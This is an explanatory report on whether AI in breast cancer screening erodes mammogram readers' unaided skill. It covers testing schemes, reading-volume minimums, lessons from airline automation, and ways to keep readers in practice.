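PERFORMS could provide the comparison group that studies of deskilling usually lack, because readers across the country judge the same cases. About 30 English centres are due to use AI in the EDITH trial. If their readers' scores without AI fell relative to those of readers elsewhere, a harder set of cases could not explain the difference. With 200 readers at the trial's centres and 500 at others, a relative fall of about two percentage points in sensitivity would probably be detectable, if readers at the same centre did not all change together. According to ISRCTN, one of EDITH's objectives is to develop a method for monitoring AI after a national rollout, and that method could include testing the readers.

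Once every centre uses AI, no unexposed readers will be left for comparison. The scheme could then reuse test sets from before AI. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* used ten sets that British readers had judged between 2012 and 2023, and an AI later read the same 600 cases. The readers' results could serve as a baseline, both for all cancers and for those the AI missed. Another comparison by Yan Chen's team used two sets containing 70 cancerous breasts in total. At the developer's threshold, a commercial AI missed 16 per cent of them, or five or six per set.

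Judging an individual reader is much harder. With about 35 cancers in a set, a reader's measured sensitivity can change by up to 16 percentage points from one set to the next by chance alone. Five or six cancers missed by the AI are far too few to judge one person, so a programme would have to pool many readers or assemble a special set.

Test scores are also a limited guide to performance in real screening. Among 452 English readers, the correlation between cancer detection in the tests and in actual screening was only 0.18, so test scores accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in real detection rates. Chance partly explains this, because a reader finds few cancers even over three years. The scheme is better at identifying a weaker group. The 56 readers whose test scores had fallen below its minimum standard at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared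 with 7.9 for the others. *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* tells programmes to compare test results with real-life data every year.

The tests may not detect that readers have become less careful in daily work. Readers know that a test contains many cancers and that no patient depends on the result, so someone who has become less careful may still concentrate for 60 cases and score as well as before. If AI weakens effort more than ability, as the Polish colonoscopy researchers suspected, unaided reading in the clinic could get worse without any change in PERFORMS scores.

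PERFORMS also can't test for never-skilling during training, because it discourages trainees from taking part. It could still compare newly qualified readers who trained with AI to those who trained without it. Even this comparison may be difficult elsewhere in Europe. Michalopoulou, Gilbert and Chen cite a 2023 survey that found large differences in how countries check the quality of reading. However, they also used the PERFORMS software to give a 40-case set to readers from several countries, so the method can be used internationally.

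### How many mammograms a reader needs

The NHS requires each mammogram reader to complete at least 5,000 readings a year. This minimum was originally based on expert opinion, and *Guidance on reporting breast images from home* repeated it in August 2025. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), which examined the records of 759 English readers and 6.1 million women, reports that the United States requires only 480 readings a year and Australia 2,000.

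| Mammograms read per year | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

Readers with more practice recalled fewer healthy women but did not find more cancers. AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume* reports a similar pattern in a Norwegian study of 121 radiologists and 2.3 million examinations. As annual readings rose from 100 to 10,000, sensitivity increased only from 87 to 90 per cent, while false positives before the consensus meeting fell from 5.3 to 3.6 per cent. At 18,000 readings, the detection rate was 3.9 cancers per 1,000 instead of 4.7. The researchers recommended 4,000 to 10,000 readings a year.

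In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 cases. The seven who did not routinely read mammograms detected about the same share of cancers as the rest (a sensitivity of 84 per cent, compared with 85) but correctly cleared fewer of the cases without cancer (a specificity of 56 per cent, compared with 66).

These studies compare different people, and none followed readers whose volume fell, so we can't conclude from them that a reader whose workload shrinks will raise more false alarms but keep finding cancers. Programmes may give more work to their better readers, and people who read more also have longer sessions, which seem to improve specificity. The readers also made the whole decision themselves, and 5,000 readings with an AI's answer on the screen may give less practice than 5,000 without it.

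AI could push many readers below the current minimums. Ninety-five Norwegian radiologists read 247,122 examinations in 2024, with two readings per examination, or about 5,200 readings per radiologist. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimated the effect of replacing one of the two readers with AI. That would halve the readings to about 2,600 per radiologist, well under the 3,500 that the European Commission's panel suggests. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* modelled triage rules that would remove 55 to 77 per cent of Norwegian examinations from human reading, leaving the same radiologists with 1,200 to 2,300 readings each.

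A programme could respond by using fewer readers. About 70 Norwegian radiologists could read 3,500 mammograms each, but the other 25 would get no screening practice. It could instead keep all 95 and give each 900 extra readings. At a minute per reading, the allowance Hovda and colleagues used, this would take about 1.1 person-years in total, a third of the time AI had saved. That seems manageable, since all screen reading takes up only 9 per cent of the work at Norway's breast centres. Radiologists also practise recognising cancer in the rest of their job, which includes examining women with symptoms.

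### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for decades, so their experience shows which skills might need the most protection. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, about three quarters of it in aircraft with a computer that handled navigation. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation. They also disabled the warnings for three instrument faults, then secretly introduced those faults.

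| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Staying on course by hand, using basic instruments, on arrival | 1 deviation in 48 assignments |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 of 16 pilots wrong |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 wrong |
| Checking a faulty altimeter against the others | 5 of 16 did not |
| Keeping a safe speed when the airspeed readings were false | 15 of 16 set off the stall warning |

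The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft, even though only two of them at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, what came next and which instrument to believe. Only one completed the navigation exercise without an error. In a 1971 experiment, pilots who had not flown for four months also kept the hand-eye skills they had learned well, but their memory for procedures faded.

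Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots before they had automation or compare them with others who flew without it, so some of the weaknesses may always have been there. Still, dealing with the faulty instruments closely resembles overseeing an AI. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not carry out the checks needed to identify the fault. Mammogram reading combines rapid recognition, which may last like a hand-eye skill, with deliberate judgement about doubtful features, which may fade.

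Watching the automation did not reliably keep the pilots in practice. Those whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and took longer to recover from the false airspeed readings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they work through the navigation themselves while the computer does it, although these results may instead arise because less able pilots find it harder to concentrate. A screening reader who forms an opinion before looking at the AI's would similarly be working through the case themselves.

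The US Federal Aviation Administration was already worried about pilots' hand-flying skills in 2013, when it urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. That year it also adopted a rule requiring simulator training in hand flying, stall recovery and coping with unreliable airspeed readings. Airlines had to comply from March 2019.

It is unclear whether such measures have restored pilots' skills, because no published study appears to have compared pilots' unaided flying before and after the American rule took effect. *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills* argues that regulators need more research before they can base training standards on evidence. In Casner's experiment, the seven pilots whose airline training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than the others. The researchers suspected that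 airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which may not prepare pilots for others. Breast screening programmes could make the same mistake by training readers on a short list of an AI's known misses.

Automation can also erode office skills. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their employer removed the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

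### Sessions without AI

A screening programme could switch the AI off for some ordinary sessions. It would probably have to schedule these sessions, because the pilots' example suggests people seldom choose the hardest kind of practice when it is optional. EDITH will do something like this as a by-product, since about a third of clinic days at each centre will have standard reading.

Nobody knows how often unaided practice sessions would be needed, or whether they would work. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided work was not enough to protect their skill. Unaided work may help only if people also get feedback on what they missed, which endoscopists rarely receive.

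Women screened in a session without AI may also be less likely to have a cancer found. In the MASAI trial, readers with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than readers without it. If a programme screened 100,000 women a year, 5 per cent of them without AI, the same difference would mean about seven fewer cancers found at screening each year, some of which would grow before anyone diagnosed them.

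The women screened in those unaided sessions would bear the risk, while the main benefit would go to others later, if the AI failed and readers still had the skill to notice. A programme could share the risk fairly by choosing sessions at random, and could tell women about it and let them opt out, as EDITH does. Even if the risk is shared fairly, withholding a system known to find more cancers is hard to justify while there is no evidence that these sessions preserve skill.

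Mammography programmes could avoid most of this problem by having readers finish a session unaided, then running the AI on the same images before sending out any results. An arbitrator would review anything that only the AI had flagged. The women would keep much of the AI's benefit, and the readers would learn within days what they had overlooked. The weakness, as with the first looks under CAD, is that readers would know a later check was coming. Colonoscopy is different because if software found a missed polyp in the recording, the patient would need another examination to benefit.

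Practising on stored cases poses no risk to patients and lets readers see many cancers in a short time. Two PERFORMS sets contain around 70 cancers and take about two hours to read at a minute per case. An English reader encounters about 45 cancers in 5,000 ordinary mammograms. A reader who works mostly with AI could do one set every month. This would exercise recognition and judgement, but not the ability to stay alert through hundreds of normal mammograms.

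### Known cancers mixed into ordinary work

To keep screeners alert, airport security software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener decides whether to stop the bag, a message reveals the test. Screeners therefore see threats regularly, get immediate feedback and never know which bag will be the next test.

Breast screening could mix mammograms from past cancer cases into the daily workload in the same way. The hospital experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's team showed this is feasible but did not test whether the extra cases kept readers in practice.

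The method could measure both effects that AI may have on readers. If the added cases were cancers that the AI had missed, the share that readers recalled with the AI on would estimate *h*₀, and the share of similar cancers that they recalled in sessions without AI would estimate *u*. If 50 readers each saw 20 such cases a year in each condition, a programme could estimate both averages to within about three percentage points. The margin for a single reader would be about 22 points, so the results could be used to monitor the programme but not to judge individuals.

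Adding twenty cancers to a reader's 5,000 mammograms would also raise the cancer rate from 9 to about 13 per 1,000, which might help the reader find cancers in the women being screened but could also cause more false alarms. The test would be hard to run, because each added case needs a believable record and earlier images, and staff must remove it before anyone sends a letter or books an appointment. Readers would also lose time and might resent being tested without warning.

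### What hospitals had adopted by late 2026

The most concrete rules in force are the NHS's, which predate modern AI and require readers to complete 5,000 readings a year and be tested regularly. As AI spreads, the NHS will have to decide whether a reading done with AI counts towards the 5,000. If it does, a reader could meet the minimum without reading any mammograms unaided.

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) describes how Banner Health, an American hospital group, puts every AI tool through a set review before trainees may use it. Banner's president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Neither hospitals nor researchers appear to have published evidence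 that such safeguards work.

Other ideas remain proposals. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that, if AI reported normal chest X-rays by itself, radiologists could be given a random selection of them to keep their sense of what normal looks like. Trainees could study a chosen set of normal cases or give a second opinion on images that the AI had called normal. Calling an image normal with confidence is a skill, and some radiologists consider it harder than spotting disease.

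Medical educators were still debating which skills to protect. The Association of American Medical Colleges warned, in *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*, that overusing AI may harm clinical skills. At a conference covered by Tanner in November 2026, Duke Health's chief health information officer, Eric Poon, asked which skills clinicians need to retain and how to train the next generation. He said that when the AI is unavailable, "everybody is uncomfortable".

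No study has shown that any of these measures preserves the unaided skill of people who work with AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Higher reading volumes are associated with fewer false alarms, and one special test set may have reduced recalls, but neither finding is about readers who use AI.

A trial would be fairly easy to run in England. Readers who use AI every day could be randomly assigned to read the same stored cases either with or without it, in monthly sessions of equal length. After a year or two, both groups would read two new test sets unaided. If readers' sensitivity typically differed from their group's average by seven percentage points, about 85 readers in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference between the groups. The NHS has several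 hundred readers, and most already take the test.
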